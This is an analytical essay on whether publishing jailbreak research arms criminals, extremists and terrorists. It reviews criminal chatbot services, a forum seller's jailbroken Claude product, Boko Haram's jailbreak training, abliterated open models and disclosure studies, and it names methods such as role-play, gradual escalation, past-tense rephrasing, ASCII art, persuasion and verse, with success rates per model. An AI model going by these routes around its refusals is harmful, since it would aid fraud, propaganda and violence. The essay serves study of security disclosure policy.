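Lin and colleagues classify EscapeGPT as "uncensored" in one place, but its traffic contained references to both GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak. Three of the other services didn't need a jailbreak because they used older OpenAI models that rarely refused. FreedomGPT's sellers charged for access to a model that anyone could download for free.

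More expensive services were not reliably better. The researchers asked the services for programs to exploit two known flaws in one piece of software. Of the 50 programs they got back, 22 compiled and none worked. The services did a little better on a training website that is vulnerable by design, where seven programs succeeded. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails that criminals had written before GPT-3.5 existed. A service built in the same way on a 2026 model would presumably do much better.

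Some sellers delivered nothing. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and forum users made the same complaint about WormGPT. Yet WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses took in $28,325 in less than two months. These payments are decent evidence that people wanted a chatbot that wouldn't refuse, but not that the seller had a working jailbreak. Counts of adverts on criminal forums, which security companies often publish, don't show that sellers have working jailbreaks either.

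Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had used the services' output in real attacks. None of the malicious programs the services produced had appeared before on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files, and nothing in collections of real phishing emails and pages closely resembled the ones the services wrote. This was a weak test, since a chatbot rarely writes the same thing twice and the researchers had only 71 real emails for comparison.

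### Where the sellers got their prompts

The clearest link is from hobbyists to criminals. Lin and colleagues extracted EscapeGPT's instructions, which contained a role-play prompt much like one on Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's website. The seller's username also echoed a phrase from the public version. EscapeGPT went on sale in August 2023, and Shen and colleagues found that Jailbreak Chat had stopped updating after May, so the hobbyists' version almost certainly came first.

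The study also covers 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where users can build a chatbot by writing instructions for an existing model. Most of them (174) ran on GPT-3.5. These chatbots and the services for sale supplied 182 jailbreak prompts. The ten words most typical of these prompts included "character", "evil" and "dan", the name of the best-known hobbyist jailbreak. The researchers compared this list with one from 744 jailbreaks that were already public and saw a similarity. The method is crude, but the words suggest role-play, with no sign of the computer-generated strings of odd characters that researchers had published in July 2023.

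Criminals may not have made all 198 chatbots. The researchers searched for suspicious keywords, used software to flag text that was "not safe for work", and then asked each chatbot for malicious code, phishing emails and scam pages. They included a chatbot if even one of three answers to a request was usable. A hobbyist's foul-mouthed role-play character could easily have ended up in the sample. On FlowGPT, the chatbots in the study averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of popular ordinary ones. But people shared a lot of explicit role-play on that site, so much of this use may have had nothing to do with crime.

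*Malla* can't show whether criminals took up persuasion, ASCII-art masking or past-tense rephrasing, because the researchers finished collecting listings before any of the three papers appeared. The cybercrime threads used in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* would be a better place to look. Anyone searching them for the papers' wording would have to allow for material that passed from criminals to researchers, since Lin and colleagues put all 182 of their prompts online.

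### From tutorial to product

*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more recent seller, a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. On 31 March, Trim posted a tutorial with six named ways of getting past Claude's refusals. On 21 June, Trim returned to the forum with a product called AI Pentest Checker, which had the Claude jailbreaks built in. A pentest (penetration test) is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, but the same tool works just as well without permission.

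Trim's product combined 14 conventional scanning tools with two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5 (from the Chinese company Z AI). Trim claimed to have bought access to Claude from a reseller on Telegram for $4.

None of this shows where Trim learned to jailbreak. One of the six methods starts with innocent professional questions, so that the model takes the user for a legitimate security tester, and then makes the harmful request. Microsoft's Crescendo paper had described gradual escalation two years earlier, and hobbyists have long pretended to be people they aren't. Trim could have picked up the idea from the paper or from hobbyists, or worked it out by trial and error. The method's name doesn't show where it came from, because people often rename techniques when they pass them on.

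Mascellino identifies one outside source, a leaked system prompt (the hidden text in which a developer tells a model how to behave). Trim said the product's instructions to Claude derived from it. The prompt supposedly came from Fable 5, the Anthropic model whose instructions Pliny the Liberator claims to have published. If it was the same text, Trim was building on a hobbyist's work, but Mascellino doesn't say who leaked the prompt.

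The story relies on research by Cato Networks, a security company that benefits when customers worry about attacks like this. Cato calls Trim the leading edge of a broader trend, but one seller is weak evidence of a trend. Trim had just as much reason to exaggerate. According to the tutorial, one method worked in 90% of attempts. Another forum user vouched for the methods in a detailed reply, but that is hardly an independent test. Mascellino mentions no victims or paying customers, only an offer of free access for the first 50 testers.

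### Far-right users

Far-right users have mostly wanted propaganda from AI models, and they have worked together to find ways of getting it. In *Say it's only fictional*, Molas and Lopes (2024) studied far-right groups on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague. They searched for posts about AI from late 2023 to the summer of 2024, read them by hand, and kept 337 relevant messages, comments and images.

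Users often asked the group for help. They asked which image generator had produced a picture, or how to get a banned symbol past a filter, and others suggested a tool or wording. In one exchange, users who wanted racist jokes tried inoffensive synonyms for an ethnic minority until one worked. Others made requests in languages other than English, expecting weaker filters. People who had lost their accounts explained what they had typed, which helped the rest learn the limits.

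As far as Molas and Lopes could observe, users developed these methods through trial and error or learned them from one another, and the two researchers didn't trace any of the methods to a paper. The persuasion and ASCII-art papers both appeared during the period they studied, so a researcher could check the posts for signs of either. Replacing a forbidden word with a harmless one serves the same purpose as drawing it in ASCII art, but it is much easier, and people probably don't need to read a paper to think of it.

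The public posts probably leave out some of the most useful exchanges. Users warned each other not to post prompts openly and asked for private messages instead, apparently because they feared that a site would delete their accounts or posts. If someone had shared a technique from a paper privately, Molas and Lopes wouldn't have seen it.

They also use "jailbreaking" loosely. Some of their examples involve hiding a slogan inside an innocent-looking picture so that a social media site won't remove it, which evades the site's moderators rather than a model's refusals. Others involve switching to a less restrictive image generator, then returning to a mainstream site to post the results.

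Developers' defences made a difference. Users complained that old tricks had stopped working and that Bing's image generator had banned most of them. One user offered a way round Bing's filter that took five to ten tries. Some preferred to pay someone else, at prices starting from $2 per post.

### Boko Haram's trainers

The most serious reports concern Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, design explosive devices and repair weapons.

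Former members of Islamic State West Africa Province, the faction aligned with Islamic State, described repeated in-person training sessions between 2023 and 2025. They said foreign operatives led the sessions, handed out laptops and explained how to write prompts and jailbreak a model. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. A former member quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* recalled the trainers giving demonstrations with a projector. The rival faction received training from different jihadist contacts.

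Islamic State has reportedly offered jailbreak training since 2023, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. If so, the training began before the persuasion, ASCII-art and past-tense papers came out, although later sessions could have included any of those techniques. We don't know where the trainers learned to jailbreak. They could have read papers, copied prompts from hobbyist forums or experimented.

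Much of what the former members described was organisation rather than clever wording. Each faction set up a specialist AI unit that managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters got answers by passing their questions up to commanders or the unit. When a chatbot refused, trained users tried to work around the refusal or asked the outside trainers for help, and when a company blocked an account, they moved to another. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists jailbreaking alongside deceptive prompting and the use of multiple accounts. A group with spare accounts and someone to call for advice can keep trying, even if none of its techniques is especially good.

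Some requests may not have needed a jailbreak. ADF Magazine quotes a former member who remembered simply asking a chatbot how to build a bomb and getting an answer. He may have been simplifying, or the answer may have been useless.

Interviews can't settle that kind of question. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, so some people were recalling sessions from two or three years earlier. Former members of an armed group may also exaggerate its sophistication or play down their own part. Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the methods would get past current safeguards, and she doesn't claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

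Other terrorism researchers have been more sceptical about the threat in general. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the criticism that many claims about terrorists and AI are based on imagined worst cases rather than demonstrated use. Juelich's interviews partly answer that criticism because they describe use, but they include much less about whether research papers helped.

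Chatbot companies are better placed to find out. They can read the conversations of users they ban and compare the wording with published prompts. But a match wouldn't show whether it was the user, a trainer or a forum member who first took the prompt from a paper.

### Models that don't need a jailbreak

Someone who wants forbidden answers can also avoid jailbreaking by using an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to download and run. Anyone with some technical skill can remove the model's refusals, either by training it further or through "abliteration", which alters the internal values that produce refusals. The article *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in July 2026, reports that one method costing under $200 cut the refusal rate of a large open model to about 1%. Most users don't need to do this themselves, because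 other people post altered models on the same public sites as the originals.

The article describes a test designed by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. The test included two models with their refusals removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. Two models are a very small sample, and Tech Against Terrorism is arguing for more testing of this sort. Still, the result isn't surprising, because a model without refusals should comply with nearly everything.

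Such a model is attractive to a terrorist because it can run on a private computer, where no company can read the conversations or close the account. *Guardrails Under Test* calls it close to an ideal terrorist technology. Nobody can recall the model once thousands of people have downloaded it. By contrast, when OpenAI retired the older models behind WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT in January 2024, all three services stopped working.

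Yet former Boko Haram members described using well-known chatbots. The group had laptops and paid subscriptions, and its trainers could presumably have supplied an altered model if they had thought it worth the trouble. Convenience probably explains much of this choice, since a commercial chatbot works on any phone, while the largest open models need far more computing power than a laptop has.

Removing a model's refusals can also make its other answers worse, and open models were weaker to begin with. Lin and colleagues compared the models behind the criminal services of 2023 and found that the older OpenAI models were better at writing malicious code and phishing material than the two downloadable ones.

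Switching to a less cautious chatbot is even easier. Trim's tutorial recommended this when Claude kept refusing, and suggested Kimi, GLM-5 and MiniMax. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, which used no jailbreaks, models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of requests in areas such as operational security (avoiding detection). A terrorist group may therefore be able to get much of the information it wants without a jailbreak, by asking plainly and claiming to be a researcher.

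A published jailbreak is therefore most useful to people who need one of the strongest closed models for something it reliably refuses to do. The number of such people depends partly on how far open models lag behind. In 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write attack code, so a criminal satisfied with that level of ability would have little reason to use a jailbreak.

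## Does publishing an attack arm people who would misuse it?

Publishing a jailbreak could help people do harm, but only if several conditions hold at once, and nobody appears to have shown that they all hold for any one paper. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A jailbreak paper creates a narrower risk, a disclosure hazard, if it might give misusers something they would otherwise lack.

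Bostrom, a philosopher, distinguished the danger of publishing specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from the danger of publishing a general idea whose details a capable reader can fill in. He added that drawing attention to something already public can also be dangerous, because a person who wants to do harm has countless options and may not know which are promising. Jailbreak papers can do all three. The string of odd characters that Willison tried was data that he had to copy exactly, while past-tense rephrasing is a general idea that readers can apply in their own words. The persuasion paper mostly drew attention to tactics that people already used, and reported which worked best.

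So publishing a technique that was already circulating isn't necessarily harmless. But Bostrom was listing possible harms, and didn't weigh them against the benefits of sharing knowledge. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make people more interested in it.

Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders varies from field to field. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) write that it depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether defenders already knew about the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get that fix to everyone who needs it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

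Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before ChatGPT existed, and their main examples involve AI that exploits people's habits. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can issue an update that stops people from trusting a familiar voice. But a company that runs a chatbot can change it for all its users at once, which by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria counts in favour of publishing jailbreaks. They also ask whether a superficial change can remove a weakness, and here the case for publishing looks weaker, because refusal training can't cover every way to phrase a request.

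For a jailbreak paper to do more harm than good, five things have to be true:

1. People who would misuse a chatbot learn of the technique, from the paper or through others.
2. They had nothing that worked as well, and would not soon have found it.
3. The technique works on a chatbot they can use, before the developer blocks it.
4. The answers help them do harm that they could not otherwise have done.
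5. This extra harm outweighs what defenders gain from publication.

If all but the last of these conditions hold, the paper has armed someone but may still have been worth publishing. Researchers use the term "counterfactual uplift" for the harmful capability that people gain beyond what they already had or would soon have found.

### Two opposing views

Creo and colleagues think ordinary users have reached a limit on how complex their jailbreaks get, and that academic research may be the only source of more complex ones. They worry that a technique discovered in a lab could then spread to people who would never have found it themselves, before developers had time to respond. This could happen, since people can paste a string or run a program that they could not have written. A news story can also reach many people who have never visited a jailbreak forum.

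Their data don't test this warning. They didn't compare use of any technique before and after its publication, and their records don't show where users learned what they typed. They acknowledge that it "remains to be seen" whether researchers could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that laypeople would replicate.

The complexity of users' messages barely changed over a year of WildChat conversations, even though researchers published jailbreaks using strings of odd characters, persuasion prompts and ASCII art during that time. This is weak evidence either way about whether publishing an attack helps people misuse it, because a few hundred people trying a new technique among nearly a million conversations would hardly have moved averages taken from a sample.

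Dangerous discoveries can also be simple, although the warning rests on the assumption that they will be complicated. People can learn something useful from a paper that they could have thought of themselves but hadn't, such as putting a question into the past tense.

However, people were using role-play and emotional appeals on chatbots long before academics wrote about them, and many papers cover old ground. Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, complained in a post on ICLR Blogposts that most jailbreak papers look the same. He compares them to the race among research groups for slightly higher scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Everyone knows that role-play works on models, so he asks researchers to stop looking for new fictional scenarios. He also asks them to stop looking for new ways to encode a request. If he is right, most papers give people who would misuse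 them little that they couldn't have found elsewhere.

But Rando was writing about scientific value, which is a poor guide to how useful a paper is to someone who would misuse it. He sees little merit in showing that a small change makes a blocked jailbreak work again, because researchers already know that blocking one jailbreak leaves the underlying weakness in place. Someone whose jailbreak has just stopped working would find a paper like that more useful than a new theory of why models fail. Some of the colleagues who replied to Rando also defended incremental papers, but for bringing people into the field and building up knowledge.

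### Do misusers hear about new techniques?

Criminals who attack ordinary software seem to follow what researchers publish. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used data that the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers around the world. For 42% of the exploited flaws they examined, an attack turned up within 30 days of disclosure.

No comparable figure exists for jailbreaks, and nobody has traced the techniques in the documented misuse cases back to a paper. Perhaps one of the trainers or forum regulars that misusers learned from had read one, in which case the misusers learned from the research indirectly, possibly without knowing it.

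What researchers release also affects who can use an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code mostly helps people with little skill, since skilled people could rebuild it from the written description. A new insight can also help skilled people if they would not have had it themselves. People gain most when they can apply the research but could not discover it independently, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

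Nearly everyone can rephrase a request in the past tense, so the effect of publishing that technique depends on how many people would have thought of it on their own. Far fewer people could have discovered how to generate jailbreak strings with a program. Most people couldn't run the program either, but they could copy a working string if the researchers printed one.

### Did they already have something as good?

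FAR.AI's tests are the best evidence of what people can do with public material. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 techniques. They developed a few themselves and took the rest from papers, public code, social media, forums and chat servers. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. A jailbreak counted as universal if it scored above 75% in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

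| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, out of 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so a hobbyist or criminal starting from scratch would have to spend more. Still, someone who wanted to misuse Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026 could have done so mostly with techniques that were already public, and one more paper would have made little difference.

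The same result also supports the case against publishing, since some of those techniques were public only because researchers had published them. Timm and colleagues don't report how many came from papers rather than forums, so we can't tell how well the combinations would have worked without those from papers.

Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept "my paper adds little to what is already public" as a reason to publish. If every researcher reasons that way, together they will eventually publish the whole toolkit. They say the same about "another group will publish it anyway", and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They do allow researchers to consider what misusers would discover or share among themselves. So the Reddit post that Zeng and colleagues cited is a fair reason for publishing the persuasion paper, but a rival laboratory's plans to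 publish the same technique would not have been.

This is a sensible rule for deciding what to publish, but a poor way to estimate a particular paper's effect. If another paper would have published the same technique a week later, the first paper gave it to misusers only a week sooner.

People can have access to every technique and still not know which ones to use. With the same 67 techniques, the expert tester's success rate was about 12 times as high as the random program's on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as high on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester concentrated on a few techniques that reliably helped, while the program often included ones that made no difference or interfered.

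That is close to what Bostrom meant by the danger of drawing attention to things. A paper that ranks old techniques by how well they work might help a misuser more than a paper that introduces a new one. But the tester relied on experience of what works, and we don't know how much of that a reader could learn from a ranking.

### Would it work before the developer fixed it?

Davies measures how well companies protect their models by how long his team at the UK's AI Security Institute takes to break them. The team broke one model in ten minutes using a public attack it already knew about, so anyone else who had come across that attack could probably have used it too. A later model took even these specialists more than seven hours to break.

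Protection also depends on the request. Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about ten minutes to get it to help with other harmful requests. Breaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, and says that models have not become much harder to break just by becoming more capable.

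Davies calls this a rough measure, and an amateur would presumably need longer or give up. The times also measure how much work an attack takes, not how long it works before a developer blocks it. Past-tense rephrasing is a better guide to that, and it still worked on OpenAI's newest models two months after the paper appeared.

Developers can block a particular prompt more easily than the mechanism behind it. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts, so they mostly wrote new ones that used the same mechanisms. Developers can sometimes block jailbreaks across a whole subject. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four subjects, the newer model was no harder to jailbreak.

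Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google is less optimistic, saying that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They may partly be describing different problems, since a company can fix one jailbreak quickly and remain vulnerable to the next.

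Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that posting a powerful jailbreak openly is unsafe, because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer responds. How long they would have depends partly on whether the researcher told the developer first. It also depends on which companies block the technique, because people can switch to a chatbot on which it still works.

### Would the answers add to real harm?

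A high attack success rate doesn't show that anyone could do more damage with the answers. Timm and colleagues required answers to be relevant, compliant and detailed, but didn't check whether they were accurate or how much they would help someone. When they compared their automated scoring with 600 answers that people had labelled, they found that it wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

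Part of their scoring used checklists of harmful details, which they compiled from a jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers. An answer could therefore score well by repeating DeepSeek's mistakes. Someone who knew how to jailbreak DeepSeek could also have got much of the same material there, without using Grok or Gemini.

Some jailbreaks also make a model's answers worse, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) as evidence that this tax may shrink as models become more capable. That study used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking real safeguards and only some from academic papers. Nineteen disguised the text with ciphers. The result is therefore a better guide to what skilled attackers get than to what a newspaper reader would get by asking a question in the past tense. A model may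 answer that kind of question with only history.

The risk also depends on the kind of harm. A phishing email is ready to send once a chatbot has written it, but a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot can describe but not supply. Davies's times suggest that companies work hardest to protect subjects where an answer could contribute to the worst outcomes. A published jailbreak is therefore most likely to work where each success does less damage.

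That is only partly reassuring. FAR.AI chose areas where misuse could be very serious and still found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two leading models.

### An invented calculation

Suppose 10,000 people would like to use a chatbot to do serious harm, and a paper describes a new jailbreak. One in ten learns about it. It works for a quarter of those who try it before the developer blocks it. Of the people who get answers this way, 4% go on to do harm that they could not have done without those answers. The columns below differ only in how many of the people who learned about the technique had nothing as good already.

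| | 80% had no equivalent | 20% had no equivalent | 2% had no equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Learn about the technique (10%) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Had no equivalent | 800 | 200 | 20 |
| It works for them before a fix (25%) | 200 | 50 | 5 |
| Do harm they could not otherwise have done (4%) | 8 | 2 | 0.2 |

The paper leads to eight extra harmful acts in one case and 0.2 in another, or one for every five such papers. Yet the cases could look identical to the police. If everyone who learned about the technique switched to it, investigators would find ten harmful acts involving it in every column (a quarter of 1,000 is 250, and 4% of 250 is ten). They might blame the paper for all ten, even though in the last column nearly all of those people would have succeeded with another jailbreak.

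Nobody has measured any of these shares, and they probably depend on one another. People who already follow jailbreaking are likely to hear about a new technique first, and they are also the most likely to have alternatives. Press coverage reaches more people without alternatives, though many of them will be less determined.

The calculation also treats having an equivalent technique as all or nothing. Someone who could have broken the same chatbot after a weekend's work still gains something from a paper that lets them do it in ten minutes, particularly if they would otherwise have given up. The calculation also gives every harmful act equal weight. A 0.2 chance of a mass-casualty attack is far worse than eight extra cases of petty fraud, so a technique that unlocked the most dangerous subjects could matter even if only a very small share of people lacked an alternative.

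### What happened when researchers disclosed software flaws

Security researchers have argued about disclosure for decades, and some have measured its effects. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks are easy to recognise. They looked for attacks on 328 software flaws during nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003, and found attacks on only 44 of them.

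Secret flaws attracted an average of 0.55 attacks per computer per day, compared with 0.45 for published flaws without a patch and 0.07 for patched flaws. But these groups contain different flaws, and some may have been more tempting to attackers from the start. Arora and colleagues therefore compared changes over time in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret. They estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that patching an already public flaw removed 0.48.

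The first estimate is unreliable because it averages eight comparisons between successive periods, and all of the increase comes from the three earliest, which end in January 2003. In the other five, the estimated effect ranged from a fall of 0.31 attacks to a rise of 0.15. When the researchers instead used a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, they estimated that publication added only 0.11 attacks. The study supports the view that disclosure attracts attackers, but it gives only a rough idea of how many.

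Bilge and Dumitras found a much larger increase. They identified 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Both sides of the argument about publishing jailbreaks could cite this result. Attackers used these flaws for months before the public heard of them, so secrecy didn't prevent attacks. But most of the early attacks affected few computers, and the large increase came after disclosure. By analogy, a jailbreak that a few dozen people share on a private Discord server could still spread much further after a paper describes it.

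Disclosure doesn't account for the whole increase, though. Attackers had already found these flaws worth using, and their use would have spread in some cases anyway. Antivirus companies also learn to recognise an attack after its flaw becomes public, so some of the increase may reflect better detection. Bilge and Dumitras had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

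Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks, and the patch usually removes it completely. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as one reason disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders. Retraining a chatbot against one jailbreak usually leaves it vulnerable to reworded versions, so publishing a jailbreak gives the public less protection to offset the risk.

Fixes are easier to deliver for a chatbot than for installed software. Arora and colleagues concluded that attacks continued after a patch came out because many users were slow to install it, but users don't have to install anything when a company changes its own chatbot. A software patch can also show attackers how a flaw works. In the honeypot study, the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when there was a patch and 40 days when there wasn't. Attackers can't inspect a hosted chatbot in the same way to see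 what its developer changed.

Someone who hears about a flaw in their own software can update it or stop using it. But if a stranger uses a jailbroken chatbot to write a convincing scam, the person who receives it can't fix the chatbot. Only the developer can block the jailbreak, and it has less reason to hurry if the harm falls on people who aren't its customers.

Finally, an attack on a honeypot is an attempt to break into a computer, whereas a successful jailbreak only produces an answer, and most hobbyists do nothing more with it. Even if jailbreaking rose after a paper as sharply as software attacks did in Bilge and Dumitras's data, much of the increase could be people trying the technique to see if it worked.

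### What defenders gain

Publication can help developers by revealing a weakness they had missed. Large AI companies employ people to look for jailbreaks, so they may already know about many of the simpler ones. Shevlane and Dafoe think technology companies in general are often better placed than attackers to make such discoveries independently. A smaller developer, or a business that builds a product on someone else's model, is more likely to learn something new from a published attack.

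Publishing an attack can also put pressure on companies to fix a problem they already know about. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study, by a team that included two of them, which found that software companies released patches sooner when someone had disclosed the flaw early. FAR.AI is trying to create the same pressure with its public leaderboard. Its minimum standard is that models withstand common public jailbreaks, and outsiders would have had much less to test them with if no techniques had been published.

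The results so far are mixed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every combination, which Timm and colleagues credit to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. They also say the makers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could have prevented those models' weaknesses with methods that other developers had described publicly and were already using. Both companies therefore had access to the attacks and the defences, but they didn't make full use of this published work, and their safeguards failed.

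Publishing a jailbreak does less harm and less good when other jailbreaks already work. If misusers can choose from dozens of techniques, another paper gives them little, and they lose little when the developer blocks the technique it describes. Publication does the most harm when the new technique breaks a model that resists all others. The benefit is greatest when a small group of misusers already relies on a technique the developer doesn't know about and has no working alternative.

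In both situations, the developer needs to know about the technique as soon as possible, and a private report could inform them without telling everyone else. Publication adds most when the developer ignores the report, or when the technique also works on models whose makers the researcher hasn't contacted.

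## How do researchers decide what to publish, and does holding back details work?

Researchers who find a jailbreak can publish everything, including their prompts and code. They can tell developers first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay, which is called coordinated disclosure. They can also describe the idea but withhold the prompts, or tell nobody. Some researchers combine these options. Zeng and colleagues, for example, warned two developers about their persuasion prompts, then published their paper without releasing the program that generated the prompts.

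How much an author can hide depends on the technique. Rephrasing a request in the past tense requires no special wording that an author could withhold. Style matters much more when an attack uses text that imitates the way a model writes out its private reasoning. In a paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison wrote about in June 2026, rewording such text to look less like the model's own reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 10%. A working example therefore helps a reader a lot, and Willison included one in his post.

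*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests written as verse. The researchers released less than those who published the other simple techniques.

| Technique | What the researchers released | What they wrote about earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense rephrasing | Code and jailbreak records | Crescendo sometimes ends with a past-tense question |
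| ASCII-art masking | Code that automates much of the work | Forum users often post ASCII art |
| Persuasion | A list of techniques and several prompts | A Reddit user had already tried it |
| Poetry | A description and a harmless sample poem | Researchers had explored it relatively little |

These accounts give little evidence of earlier use. One Reddit post shows that somebody had tried persuasion, but it doesn't show that the technique was common among hobbyists. Bisconti and colleagues call verse "a relatively unexplored domain in adversarial research", which leaves open whether hobbyists had been writing poems to chatbots for years. None of the four teams appears to have searched forums systematically for earlier examples, even though one of the main reasons researchers give for publishing is that a technique is already circulating. The 1,405 prompts that Shen and colleagues collected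 would have been an easy place to start.

The poetry paper has no ethics section. Bisconti and colleagues say only that they left out operational details for safety. They don't mention telling developers about the technique, though they may have told them.

### The poems that stayed private

Bisconti and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian that asked for help with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, or AI systems that escape human control. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models and counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three language models judged it unsafe. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 62% of the poems, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

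They give no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so the 62% doesn't show how much the verse added. A second experiment made that comparison with 1,200 harmful requests from a public test set. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, turned the requests into verse, and the average success rate rose from 8% to 43%. The rise was much smaller for some companies' models, from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's and from 2% to 9% for OpenAI's. The judges could mark an answer unsafe for going along with a request, so some of the answers counted as successes may have contained little that anyone could use.

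Keeping the poems private did little to hide the technique, because its name describes most of it. DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) put the idea in its headline within a month. Infobae's *Un estudio demuestra que la IA falla al analizar textos* (2026) quotes Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, saying that the team wrote the poems themselves with limited literary skill. The second experiment had already shown that a language model could write such poems instead. Bisconti and colleagues also ranked all 25 models by how often the poems worked, which may help a misuser more than the poems would have.

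Withholding the poems hindered other researchers more. The team gave DeepSeek-R1 five of the private poems as examples of style, so nobody outside the team could repeat the experiment exactly. Within weeks, Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, objected that withholding the poems made the results hard to check. Queiroz also pointed out that the study doesn't separate the effect of verse from that of unusual or complicated language. With access to the poems, another team could have tested this by rewriting them as equally ornate prose.

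No clearly independent replication seems to have appeared. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), published about six months later, comes closest. It found that verse raised the success rate from 10% to 47% on Qwen3-14B, a downloadable model that was not among the original 25. But it used the original study's test set, verse-writing model and three judges, and it may come from the same laboratory. Taranda (2026), in the Latvian magazine opinion piece *Ar dzejoli var apiet MI drošības noteikumus. Ko tas mums īsti pasaka?*, describes a follow-up by the original researchers in which a model could tell verse from prose very accurately. If so, a failure to recognise poems does not fully explain why the jailbreak works.

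The lack of an independent replication is poor evidence that withholding details worked. Academics get little credit for repeating someone else's experiment, and a hobbyist who tried a poem would have had no reason to write it up as a study. Nobody appears to have counted poems in chat logs or on forums before and after November 2025. Withholding details fairly clearly hinders other researchers, but whether it has any benefit is unknown.

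The secrecy also wasn't complete. Around May 2026, The Indian Express's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reported that the researchers had by then used poetry on 31 systems, and it printed a line from one of their prompts. One line isn't enough to rebuild the prompt, but reporters want examples, and a team that seeks publicity will find it hard to withhold all of them.

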